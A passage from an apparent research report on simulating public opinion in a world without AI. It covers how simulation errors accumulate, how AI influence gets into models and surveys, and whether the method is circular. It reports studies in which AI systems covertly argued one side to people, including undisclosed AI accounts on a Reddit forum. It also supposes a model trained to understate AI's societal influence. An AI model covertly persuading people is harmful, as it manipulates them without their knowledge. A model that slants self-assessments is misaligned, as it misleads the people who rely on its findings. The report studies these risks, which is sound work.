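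A stronger reply comes from comparisons with the older models, which have validation problems of their own. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that OpinioNet followed real opinion trends on social media more closely than Friedkin–Johnsen and two other classic models. OpinioNet's agents represent whole ideological communities, and the system explicitly models outside events, network structure and people's reluctance to change. Combining a language model's reading ability with a rule that researchers can inspect seems more promising than leaving everything to the agents. However, the comparison relied on social-media users, who are a poor sample of the public.

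Some researchers accept the method for limited purposes. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* distinguishes exploring possibilities, where language-model agents can be useful, from explanation and prediction, which need much stronger evidence. Exploring with a simulated society could help a researcher discover, for example, that the result depends heavily on how often people discuss politics with relatives. A claim that 54 per cent would support stricter gun laws is a prediction, so it needs the stronger evidence.

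### Half a point a month

Suppose the agents are slightly too easy to persuade by arguments for gun control, so that each simulated month adds half a percentage point of support that real people wouldn't have added. Nobody would notice half a point in a test lasting one month. After four years, if nothing corrects it, the error is

$$48 \times 0.5 = 24 \text{ points}.$$

A public that should be at 54 per cent ends up at 78. Random errors are much less harmful because they partly cancel. If each month's error were typically half a point but equally likely to go either way, the total error after 48 months would typically be about 3.5 points. Averaging many runs of the simulation would reduce this random error, but not the systematic error of 24 points.

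Errors don't always accumulate this way. In Sukiennik and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o's ratings of China were too low, but they fell at about the same rate as the real ones over 20 years. Zhu and colleagues started their agents with average attitudes ranging from −7.6 to 7, and the simulated trends were similar. In both cases, a steady supply of real news probably kept the agents' attitudes from drifting. News can do this only if the agents interpret it correctly and it belongs in the world being simulated.

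A researcher could also hold the agents close to their 2022 opinions, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model does. If a tenth of any departure from the 2022 level disappeared each month, the half-point monthly bias would level off at an error of about 5 points. But the same pull would suppress real change. If support would have risen steadily by 4 points over the four years, the simulation would show a rise of less than 1 point.

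If the bias were half a point a month both with and without AI, it would cancel in a paired estimate. If it were 0.5 points a month in one society and 0.45 in the other, the difference would reach 2.4 points by the end, more than half of a 4-point AI effect. The simulated people would have different conversations in the two societies from the first month, so there is little reason to expect the biases to match that closely. A researcher could use polls to correct the drift each year, but only in the society with AI.

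### Which news should the agents read?

The agents need news, but the real news from 2023 to 2026 comes from a world with AI. A researcher can easily delete every article that mentions AI, but this leaves a gap. In Zhu and colleagues' design, each agent picks 24 articles from 100. If 10 of the 100 are about AI and the researcher removes them, the agents will read more of the other 90. In a world without AI, editors would have replaced those 10 with other stories, which were never written.

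Many of the remaining stories also depend on AI to some degree. Zhu and colleagues treat the 2022 American ban on chip exports to China as a turning point in attitudes. The ban belongs in the no-AI world because the United States announced it that October, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. But the United States tightened the rules a year later, when demand for AI chips had soared. Without AI, it might have done so at the same time, later, or not at all.

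For gun laws, the Supreme Court's June 2024 ruling that the government may disarm people under domestic-violence restraining orders is fairly safe to include, because the case began before ChatGPT. The presidential election that November would certainly have taken place, but a campaign without AI might have ended differently. Some events depend more on chance than on AI. The bullet that grazed Donald Trump's ear in July 2024 missed killing him by centimetres, and in even a slightly different world the shooting might have ended differently or not happened. Keeping the real event is a reasonable convention, since the researcher wants to remove AI, not change every chance event. The same convention should apply in both simulated societies.

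Alternatively, a language model could write the news as the simulation runs, so that events follow from what the agents do. This would avoid borrowing from the real record, but any error in one month's news would affect the next month's.

A better approach is to run the simulation with several different lists of events. One list could contain only events that AI is unlikely to have affected, another could keep everything except stories about AI, and others could change the winner of the 2024 election. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) did something similar on a small scale, running agents based on survey respondents with and without ten outside events, some favourable to a transport policy and some unfavourable. If support for stricter gun laws came out at 51 per cent with one list and 57 with another, the 6-point difference due to the choice of events would be larger than a 4-point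 AI effect.

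## How does AI influence get into the simulation?

A researcher can cross events that depend on AI off a list, but other influences are harder to find. AI may have changed the opinions of the people a model imitates, the text the model learned from, the surveys the researcher relies on, and how the model tends to answer. The researcher may also use AI tools to build the simulation.

Only changes in people's opinions count as part of the AI effect. The other influences can change a simulated percentage even if nobody has changed their mind, so they add errors on top of any AI effect that remains in the simulation.

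### Changed minds

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether a writing assistant could influence its users. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with a favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. A critical assistant moved opinion about as much in the other direction. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

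This assistant was far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, and the researchers chose a topic few people have entrenched views on. The survey also came soon after the writing, so it couldn't show whether the change lasted.

Newer models can change minds on contested policies, but most of the change fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted participants' agreement by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. After 5 to 10 months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

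People rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them for 14 minutes, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes-or-no question by about 1 percentage point, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

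The 1-point result is good evidence that covert persuasion is weak, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the AI effect. The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the experiment measured only what covert argument adds to the effect of ordinary use. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's view, which pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A chatbot that leans the same way with everyone could change the national average more, even if its effect on each person were the same size.

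If a quarter of adults had each had a conversation in which a chatbot argued for stricter gun laws, and support for such laws among these adults were still 2 points higher as a result, national support would be half a point higher. An AI effect of 4 points would need other causes as well, such as repeated conversations, opinions spreading from person to person, or the effects of AI on jobs and the news.

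Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, so one might expect visible results by now. The lack of them is some evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one, because nobody could recognise a half-point shift in the polls without comparing them with a public that AI had not reached.

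If AI's real effect on opinion is a point or less for most political questions, even a simulation that retained all of it would be off by at most a point on those questions as a result. But that simulation would be useless for measuring the effect, and other sources of error could easily be larger than the effect.

### AI-written text

A model learns about public opinion largely from the web, and AI now writes or edits much of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 5 million pages saved between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

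Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10 per cent of the English-language pages it sampled in July, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Pew's restriction to English can't explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. Part of the difference is probably due to how the two studies handled detection errors. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted their estimate for AI text that detectors miss and human text that they flag by mistake.

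Pew Research Center found signs of AI on a higher share of new pages, 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

These figures don't show how much of the political argument online comes from AI. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of roofers and dog walkers, but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most connected ones. A model learns more about subjects like gun politics from newspapers than from small-business sites. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9 per cent of them.

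Political forums contain some AI text that nobody labelled at the time. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the more than 1,500 comments these accounts posted, many of them tailored to a user's inferred age, gender or politics. The comments are a tiny part of Reddit, but anyone collecting human arguments from the forum before the researchers disclosed the experiment would have had no reason to exclude them.

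AI-written text can change a simulation without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 54 per cent of the human-written posts about gun laws favour stricter ones, compared with 60 per cent of the AI-written posts, and that AI writes 24 per cent of all the posts. A model that learned from the whole collection would find

$$0.76 \times 54 + 0.24 \times 60 = 55.4 \text{ per cent}$$

in favour. The extra 1.4 points would appear in the simulated no-AI public even if no reader had been persuaded.

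Text that people write with AI's help can also exaggerate how much their opinions have changed. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about half a standard deviation, but the opinions in the later survey by only about a fifth of one. A model trained on the posts would learn from a shift more than twice as large as the one in the survey.

AI has changed the style of the web too. Em dashes appear twice as often as they did in 2023, and words that AI favours, such as "delve", appear more than twice as often, according to Pew figures quoted in Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research*. The figures cover all web text, so they don't show whether people have adopted the style in their own writing. If people have, detectors that look for AI's habits will flag more human writing by mistake, and AI text will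 be harder to filter out of a training set.

### Survey answers from machines

Surveys supply party shares for the population frame, answers for digital twins, examples for fine-tuning, and the figure for actual opinion in the gap estimate. An AI program that poses as a respondent can distort all of these.

The risk that AI is answering a survey depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Anyone can join an *opt-in* panel, often for a small reward per survey. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents (2026), its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar each, could earn 30,000 dollars a month. Pew instead draws home addresses at random and invites people by post. Its respondents take fewer than two surveys a month, so someone who had AI answer them would earn about 22 dollars a month.

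Bogus answers are common on opt-in panels, but most do not seem to come from AI. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 respondents that included trap questions. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18 per cent failed at least one trap. When asked to write an answer in their own words, only 1 per cent gave one that looked like AI. Mercer notes that those answers had an obvious style and that subtler ones may have been missed. The survey is also two years old, and AI agents have since become much better at completing online tasks.

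Even a small share of fake respondents can matter when the effect of interest is small. Pew finds that bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the question. Suppose 58 per cent of real people want stricter gun laws, but 5 per cent of a poll's respondents are programs that say yes 90 per cent of the time. The poll will show

$$0.95 \times 58 + 0.05 \times 90 = 59.6 \text{ per cent}.$$

A gap estimate would count the extra 1.6 points as an effect of AI on public opinion. If the programs instead answer as realistic personas, part of the poll becomes a silicon sample. The poll results then move towards the simulator's answers, which makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

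A researcher can largely avoid this problem by using panels recruited at random. Surveys from before late 2022 should be free of chatbot answers, but they may still contain careless answers from people who rushed through for the money.

### Leanings from post-training

Two models that learned from the same web text can answer political questions differently because their developers trained them on different examples of how an assistant should respond. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured this by training the same base models on different sets of conversations. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

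The WildChat dataset contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and the Alpaca dataset contains instructions and answers that a language model generated. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Most of the change with WildChat came in the first tenth of training. The next stage, in which developers train a model to prefer some answers over others, usually changed the model's stances much less.

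Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made the models more neutral because many of its conversations came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to avoid taking sides.

The study measured the stances that models express without a persona. A model playing a Texan gun owner might not express them, but a persona doesn't always remove them. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers remained unrepresentative even when the prompt specified which group to answer for. Post-training also narrows the range of answers, which is probably why GPT-4o's personas repeated themselves so often.

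### The researcher's own tools

Researchers who simulate people often use AI for other parts of the work. A language model may write the personas' life stories, suggest survey questions, summarise four years of news or sort free-text answers into yes, no and unsure.

Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the sorting and checked 100 of its classifications by hand, agreeing with 92. That accuracy is enough to detect a 38-point change in a model's stance. Whether it is enough to detect an AI effect of a few points depends on the direction of the mistakes. If GPT-4o misread 8 answers in 100 and every mistake turned a no into a yes, estimated support would be 8 points too high. If equal numbers of mistakes went in each direction, they would cancel out.

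A paired estimate may not remove these mistakes, because people in the two worlds may express themselves differently, and a coding model trained on recent text may classify one group's answers more accurately than the other's. Bias in the choice of questions is harder to correct. A model asked for the important issues of 2026 will list those of a world with AI, and subtracting one world's results from the other's cannot recover opinions on an issue the survey left out.

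No study has measured how much these choices together affect a no-AI estimate. They are the easiest influence to remove, because people can write the questions and code a few thousand answers themselves.

### How influence feeds on itself

These influences can reinforce one another. A chatbot changes what people write, developers train the next chatbot on that writing, and the new chatbot influences people again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the diversity of opinion.

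One mathematical model of AI influence contains one AI system and a number of people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how fast gun crime is rising. Each person makes noisy observations of it. The AI collects everyone's beliefs, combines them and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. For example, a woman who thinks gun crime is rising fast hears her own view repeated by the chatbot and becomes more confident. Her increased confidence then feeds into the chatbot's later reports, which influence everyone else.

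The outcome depends on how much they trust one another. Let $N$ be the total number of people and AI systems, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group fails to settle on the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people and one AI system, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold. Above the threshold, people grow steadily more confident in a wrong answer, whereas below it their own observations eventually lead everyone to the right one.

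Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the condition is harder to meet in a country of millions than it looks. People also check facts elsewhere. The theorem applies to questions with a true answer, so it bears on support for gun laws only through factual beliefs, such as beliefs about the crime rate.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On all four topics, taken from r/ChangeMyView, the agents converged near one extreme. In the run on Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the Supreme Court, their average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This illustrates how a loop could work, but it is weak evidence that the same happens among people, because language-model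 agents agree more easily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 real users over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts if each version had learned from more recent human text.

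A sudden change at a known date is better evidence than a gradual decline, but other things may have changed at the same time. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. It also comes from what people typed to a chatbot, and someone may ask about fewer political subjects without changing their opinion on any of them.

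Because of this loop, researchers have reason to be wary of choosing the newest model by default, even if it is the most capable simulator. This does not settle whether the whole method is circular.

### What each design keeps out

A training cutoff before late 2022 keeps out nearly all of this influence, but not the influence of recommender systems, which had been choosing which posts and videos people saw for years. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments that found recommenders creating echo chambers and others that did not, and say reviews of the evidence have reached no firm conclusion. Under this report's definition, the no-AI world keeps recommenders, so their influence belongs in the estimate. A researcher who wanted to know what people would think without any machine learning would need a model trained on much older text.

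The table compares the four designs. A pre-AI model blocks the most AI influence, provided the researcher uses it as a base model and takes care with the briefing on later events. A simulated society picks up any AI influence present in the model that runs its agents or in the news they read. The statistical design avoids language models, but it has to learn from records made after AI spread, and it can subtract only the influence that those records identify.

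| Source of influence | Current model told to ignore AI | Pre-AI model with a briefing | Simulated society | Statistical model rerun without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions that AI has changed | Not blocked | Blocked, except through the briefing | Depends on the agents' model and news | Blocked only where records identify the influence |
| AI-written text | Not blocked | Blocked, except through the briefing | Depends on the agents' model and news | Blocked only where records identify the text |
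| AI answers in surveys | Not blocked | Blocked if all survey data predate late 2022 | Blocked in the starting opinions if they predate late 2022 | Not blocked, unless respondents are verified |
| Leanings from post-training | Blocked only with a base model | Blocked with a base model | Blocked only if the agents run on a base model | Blocked |
| The researcher's AI tools | Blocked only if people do the work | Blocked only if people do the work | Blocked only if people do the work | Blocked only if people do the work |

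## Is it circular to use AI to model a world without AI?

Every design for estimating no-AI opinion relies on AI, on records from a world with AI, or on both. The obvious objection is that this is circular. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. AI may have changed public opinion since late 2022, and any change has affected the text and surveys that people have produced since then.
2. Language models learn what people think from that text and those surveys.
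3. A language model's estimate of no-AI opinion will therefore contain an unknown amount of AI's influence.
4. To find out how much, a researcher would have to compare the estimate with real no-AI opinion.
5. The only way to learn about no-AI opinion is to simulate it with a language model.

Therefore, nobody can have good reason to trust the estimate.

Some of these steps don't hold for every design. Step 2 is false of a pre-AI model, because it learned from older text. Step 4 leaves out indirect evidence, such as how often a model uses other kinds of information it was told to ignore. Step 5 leaves out old surveys, which are some evidence about no-AI opinion, though weaker evidence each year. But the objection applies almost fully to a current chatbot told to ignore AI.

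### Origins, evidence and interests

People who call the method circular may be objecting to where the simulator came from, to the evidence for trusting it, or to who made it, and each objection needs a different answer.

The causal objection is that the simulator is a product of the world with AI, whose influence it has to subtract. Many good sources are also shaped by what they are used to study. A linguist who studies how English has changed since 1950 speaks today's English, and a human expert who estimated no-AI opinion would also have lived through four years of chatbots. AI's influence on the simulator is a problem only if it changes the simulator's estimates.

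Suppose an engineer wants to measure how much a steel bar expands when heated. A one-metre bar grows by about 1.2 millimetres when heated by 100 degrees Celsius. If the engineer uses a steel ruler heated along with the bar, the ruler grows in the same proportion and the bar still seems to be one metre long. An equally hot ruler made of Invar, an alloy that expands about a tenth as much as steel, would show about 1.1 millimetres of growth.

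The evidential charge is that researchers judge the simulator's reliability by evidence that AI has shaped. Some answers in a 2026 poll may come from AI programs, and experts who judge whether a simulated public seems plausible may have formed their views partly by talking to chatbots. The charge doesn't apply to a poll from 2021, but matching that poll shows only that the simulator can reproduce the public of 2021, and the researcher wants to know about 2026.

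The political objection is that the companies whose influence is being measured also supply the models used to measure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell widely used chatbots, and their models are among the most capable simulators. A company could affect the result without falsifying anything. If it trained its model to downplay AI's influence on society, perhaps to avoid sounding boastful, the model might also understate that influence in a simulation.

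Using an AI company's model to estimate opinion in a world without AI creates a conflict of interest, but that doesn't by itself make the reasoning circular. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, so regulators require them to register their plans and submit detailed data. A researcher can similarly publish the prompts in advance and use models with downloadable weights or models trained by universities. These precautions make the result harder to tamper with, but they don't help if the method could only have produced one answer.

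### When a source vouches for itself

The evidential charge is closest to what philosophers call *epistemic circularity*, which is using a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. This doesn't work because a dishonest man would also say yes.

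Some circularity of this kind seems unavoidable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. One way is to collect many perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and count how many are true. But checking these beliefs also relies on sense perception, whether someone looks out of the window or at a photograph.

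Alston concludes that this argument can still justify trust in perception. Its premises are only reports about goldfinches and the like, and don't include the claim that perception is reliable. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, the premises are justified and the conclusion can be too. The argument cannot convince anyone who really doubts perception, since that person would also doubt the premises. Alston adds that defending every premise in turn would eventually lead back to the conclusion, and that this is true of all beliefs.

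Defending simulated publics on the grounds that all knowledge is circular in the end goes beyond Alston's argument, which mainly concerns what he calls *basic* sources, those whose reliability we cannot support without using them. We cannot check perception without perceiving something, but we can check a language model's account of today's public by telephoning a thousand people. Alston also concedes, in a later book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a reliable crystal ball could pass the same kind of test as perception. The test therefore doesn't show which sources to trust, so it can't help a researcher decide whether to trust a simulator.

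The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with a story, retold in Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, about a driver called Roxanne who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. After many days of recording only matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Her gauge happens to work, but she hasn't learned that it does, because she never looked in the tank.

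Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a similar example about testing your own colour vision. Someone holds up cards, and for each card that looks red, you conclude that it is red and count a success. You know before you start that every card that looks red will count as a success, and your record would be just as good if red things always looked green to you.

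Vogel proposed a ban on using any rule of reasoning to support belief in its own reliability. Cohen argues that the ban doesn't identify what is wrong with such reasoning. Suppose an oracle tells you that if your colour vision works ten times in a row, it is reliable. After judging the colours of ten cards, you need only simple logic to conclude that it is. The ban must then either forbid a valid deduction or, if it covers only generalisations from past cases, allow the absurd conclusion. On Cohen's account, the exercise gives you no new reason to trust your eyes, even though no single step is faulty.

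A careful researcher would avoid Roxanne's crude reasoning but could easily make a subtler version of the same mistake. A team might simulate no-AI opinion on 500 questions, have a second language model rate the answers as plausible, and take the ratings as support for the method. If both models learned from the same text, the ratings are not a fully independent check on the answers.

Success on earlier polls doesn't change this. Cohen discusses the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's example of a woman, Starla, who knows that her newspaper is reliable. Reading and believing today's first sentence gives her no extra reason to expect the second to be true. Similarly, if a simulator did well on the polls of 2021, producing another 500 percentages that nobody can check adds no evidence that it is reliable.

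Michael Bergmann distinguishes harmless circularity from the harmful kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that circular reasoning cannot restore trust in a source once there is reason to doubt it. For example, if you suspect that your colour vision is faulty, looking at more coloured cards won't help. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, he argues that theories of justification designed to avoid the problem face much the same difficulties as his own. The philosopher Bondy disputes both Bergmann's defence and Alston's.

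By Bergmann's standard, a simulator cannot be used to confirm its own estimate of no-AI opinion, because there are already reasons to doubt it. The project begins from the suspicion that AI has affected what people write, and in experiments with date limits, models have used knowledge they were told to ignore. But doubt cannot be the whole explanation. According to the encyclopedia, Roxanne has no doubts about her gauge and still learns nothing. Similarly, a researcher who has never thought about contamination is no better off than one who worries about it.

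Circular reasoning may be more defensible when a source provides a lot of material. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes trusting a witness merely because he says he is reliable from critically examining a large body of his testimony. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) likewise argues that fairly modest restrictions can block reasoning like Roxanne's without ruling out everything that resembles it. A simulated public that answers thousands of questions may contradict itself, as a witness who talks for hours may, but its answers could also be consistent and still all contain the same influence.

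### Better thermometers from worse ones

Scientists once had a similar problem with measuring temperature, as Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The scale on an ordinary mercury thermometer is based on the assumption that mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, scientists had to compare the expansion with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

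People got around the problem gradually. Early instruments could show only that one thing was hotter than another, but people came to trust them because they mostly agreed with touch. People could then use them to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but an instrument gives the same reading both times.

In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, in which each new standard at first relies on an earlier one and later corrects it.

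Researchers could improve simulations of today's public by starting with a rough simulator, comparing it with polls, and correcting both. They could sometimes find that the poll is wrong, for instance because bogus respondents say yes to everything.

The same process could make estimates of no-AI opinion less accurate. Regnault's thermometers were in contact with things that really were hot or cold, and he could boil water whenever he needed to, but researchers have no access to the no-AI public of 2026. If they keep correcting a simulator until it matches current polls, they also build into it whatever effect AI has had on opinion, even as its estimates of actual opinion improve.

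Iteration is more promising for modeling how people react to arguments and news, because researchers can run new experiments on these reactions every year and correct the simulator's mistakes.

### A test for vicious circles

These cases suggest that the circularity is vicious when the procedure would give the same estimate of AI's effect whether or not AI had changed opinion.

Reid's method fails the equivalent test for honesty because the man gives the same answer whether or not he is honest. Roxanne's list would also show perfect matches even if her gauge were broken, and the hot steel ruler shows no growth however much the bar expands. The Invar ruler passes because its reading changes when the bar grows.

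The test draws on an old idea, which Titelbaum defends, that an investigation can't support a conclusion it could never have undermined. He calls such an investigation *no-lose* and illustrates it with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise by inventing convincing ones. The jester is a ladies' man and all his stories are true, but the king learns nothing from them, because they would have been just as convincing if the jester had made them up.

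A model prompted to describe a public untouched by AI will describe a believable one whether or not it can tell what AI has changed, so a believable description is not evidence that the model has removed AI's influence.

The test is better than a ban on using AI, because a ban would rule out even a pre-AI model trained on text that AI has hardly affected. It is also better than asking whether anyone doubts the source, since Roxanne's ignorance doesn't make her method good. The test also applies to the whole procedure, so a method can fail it even if each step looks reasonable.

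The test checks only whether a simulation supplies any evidence. It makes no claim about knowledge in general, although it resembles a controversial theory of knowledge. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. Vogel has argued that some ordinary knowledge doesn't meet this condition. If you left ice cubes in the hot sun an hour ago, you know they have melted, although you would still believe it if they somehow hadn't. You know this because you have seen ice melt many times. Nobody has seen several publics with and without AI, so a simulation has to supply the evidence itself.

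The test can often be applied even though nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without AI to see whether the verdict changes. An engineer who knows that a ruler and a bar are both steel can predict, before heating them, that they will expand together and the ruler won't show the bar's expansion. Similarly, knowing what a simulator learned from and which figures go into the estimate can reveal a good deal about what could change the verdict.

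A procedure can pass the test and still be wrong, just as a scale that always adds two kilograms responds to your weight but misstates it. Passing means only that the estimate contains some information about AI's effect. The amount depends on how much of AI's influence remains in the simulation.

### The arithmetic of retained influence

Suppose 60 per cent of adults now support a tax on sugary drinks, and 50 per cent would support it in the no-AI world. The true AI effect is 10 points. Let $k$ be the retained influence, the share of that effect left in the simulation. If the simulator has no other faults, it will put no-AI support at $50 + 10k$ per cent, and

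$$\text{estimated AI effect} = 60 - (50 + 10k) = 10(1-k).$$

| Retained influence, $k$ | Simulated no-AI support | Estimated AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 52% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 58% | 2 points |
| 1 | 60% | 0 points |

Circularity defeats the method completely when $k$ is 1, because the estimate is then zero even if AI has moved opinion by 30 points. When $k$ is 0.8, the estimate responds to AI's effect, but so weakly that other errors can easily hide the response. The paired estimate shrinks in the same way if the simulation of the actual world correctly gives 60 per cent.

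The strength of the evidence depends on $k$. Suppose the simulator's other errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. With $k$ at 0.8, a reported effect of 2 points is only about 1.25 times as likely if AI moved opinion by 10 points as if it did nothing, which is hardly evidence at all. With $k$ at 0.2, a reported effect of 8 points is about 35 times as likely if AI moved opinion by 10 points as if it did nothing.

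If a researcher knew $k$, they could correct the estimate by dividing it by $1-k$. With $k$ at 0.8, a reported effect of 2 points becomes $2/0.2 = 10$ points. But if they know only that $k$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, the same 2 points could mean a true effect of anywhere from 5 to 20 points. The correction also magnifies every other error, so dividing by 0.2 turns a 3-point error into a 15-point one.

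As long as $k$ is between 0 and 1, retained influence can only make AI's effect look smaller than it is. A large reported effect therefore can't come from retained influence, although it could come from the simulator's other errors. A reported effect near zero could mean that AI changed little or that the simulation removed little of AI's influence, so the method is a poor way to show that AI has been harmless. A company that wanted to show this would have a reason to choose a simulator with a high $k$.

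Retained influence can also fall outside that range. A model trained on many warnings about chatbots swaying voters might subtract too much AI influence. If it estimated no-AI support for the tax at 45 per cent, $k$ would be −0.5 and the estimated effect 15 points. If post-training had instead made the model's answers more favourable to the tax than those of the AI-influenced public, its estimate might be 62 per cent. Then $k$ would be 1.2, and AI would seem to have reduced support by 2 points.

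### Why agreement between models proves little

Models from different companies can agree closely and still all be wrong. Suppose five companies' models estimate the AI effect at between 1.8 and 2.2 points, but the true effect is 10 points. The models' retained influence then lies between 0.78 and 0.82, and each estimate is about 8 points too low.

For any two of the models,

$$\text{estimate}_1 - \text{estimate}_2 = 10(1-k_1) - 10(1-k_2) = 10(k_2-k_1).$$

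Comparing models can show that one retains more of AI's influence than another, but not how much they all retain, because any influence they share cancels out. Similarly, steel rulers heated along with a steel bar would agree on its length without revealing that it had expanded. Models that learned from much of the same web text are likely to share a good deal of AI's influence, just as they share other errors. Alston makes a related point about perception. Asking another person to check whether a bird is a goldfinch hardly changes the logic, because that check also relies on perception.

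Disagreement between models would be more informative than agreement. If one model gave an AI effect of 2 points and another gave 8, at least one would have to be wrong. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed with one another, so he knew they could not all be right. His air thermometers agreed, but they could still have shared an error.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman suggests that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, we would notice because it would produce so many contradictions. A systematic fault, such as red always looking green, could go unnoticed. AI's influence on a simulator is probably more like the systematic fault, since text that leans slightly one way on many subjects won't make the simulator's answers contradict one another.

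Agreement between two models can be strong evidence if they retain different amounts of AI's influence. If $E$ is the true effect and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the shares of it that the models retain, their estimates are $E(1-k_1)$ and $E(1-k_2)$. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ, the estimates can be equal only if $E$ is zero. So if a pre-AI model and a current one both gave estimates of about zero, and both were otherwise accurate, AI probably had little effect. The researcher would need evidence from outside the simulations that the models differ in $k$, and that one isn't simply better at imitating people.

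### The climate without human emissions

Climate scientists also estimate what would have happened in a world nobody can observe. They run climate models with only natural influences, such as changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions, and then again with greenhouse gases and other human influences added. They compare both sets of results with measured temperatures.

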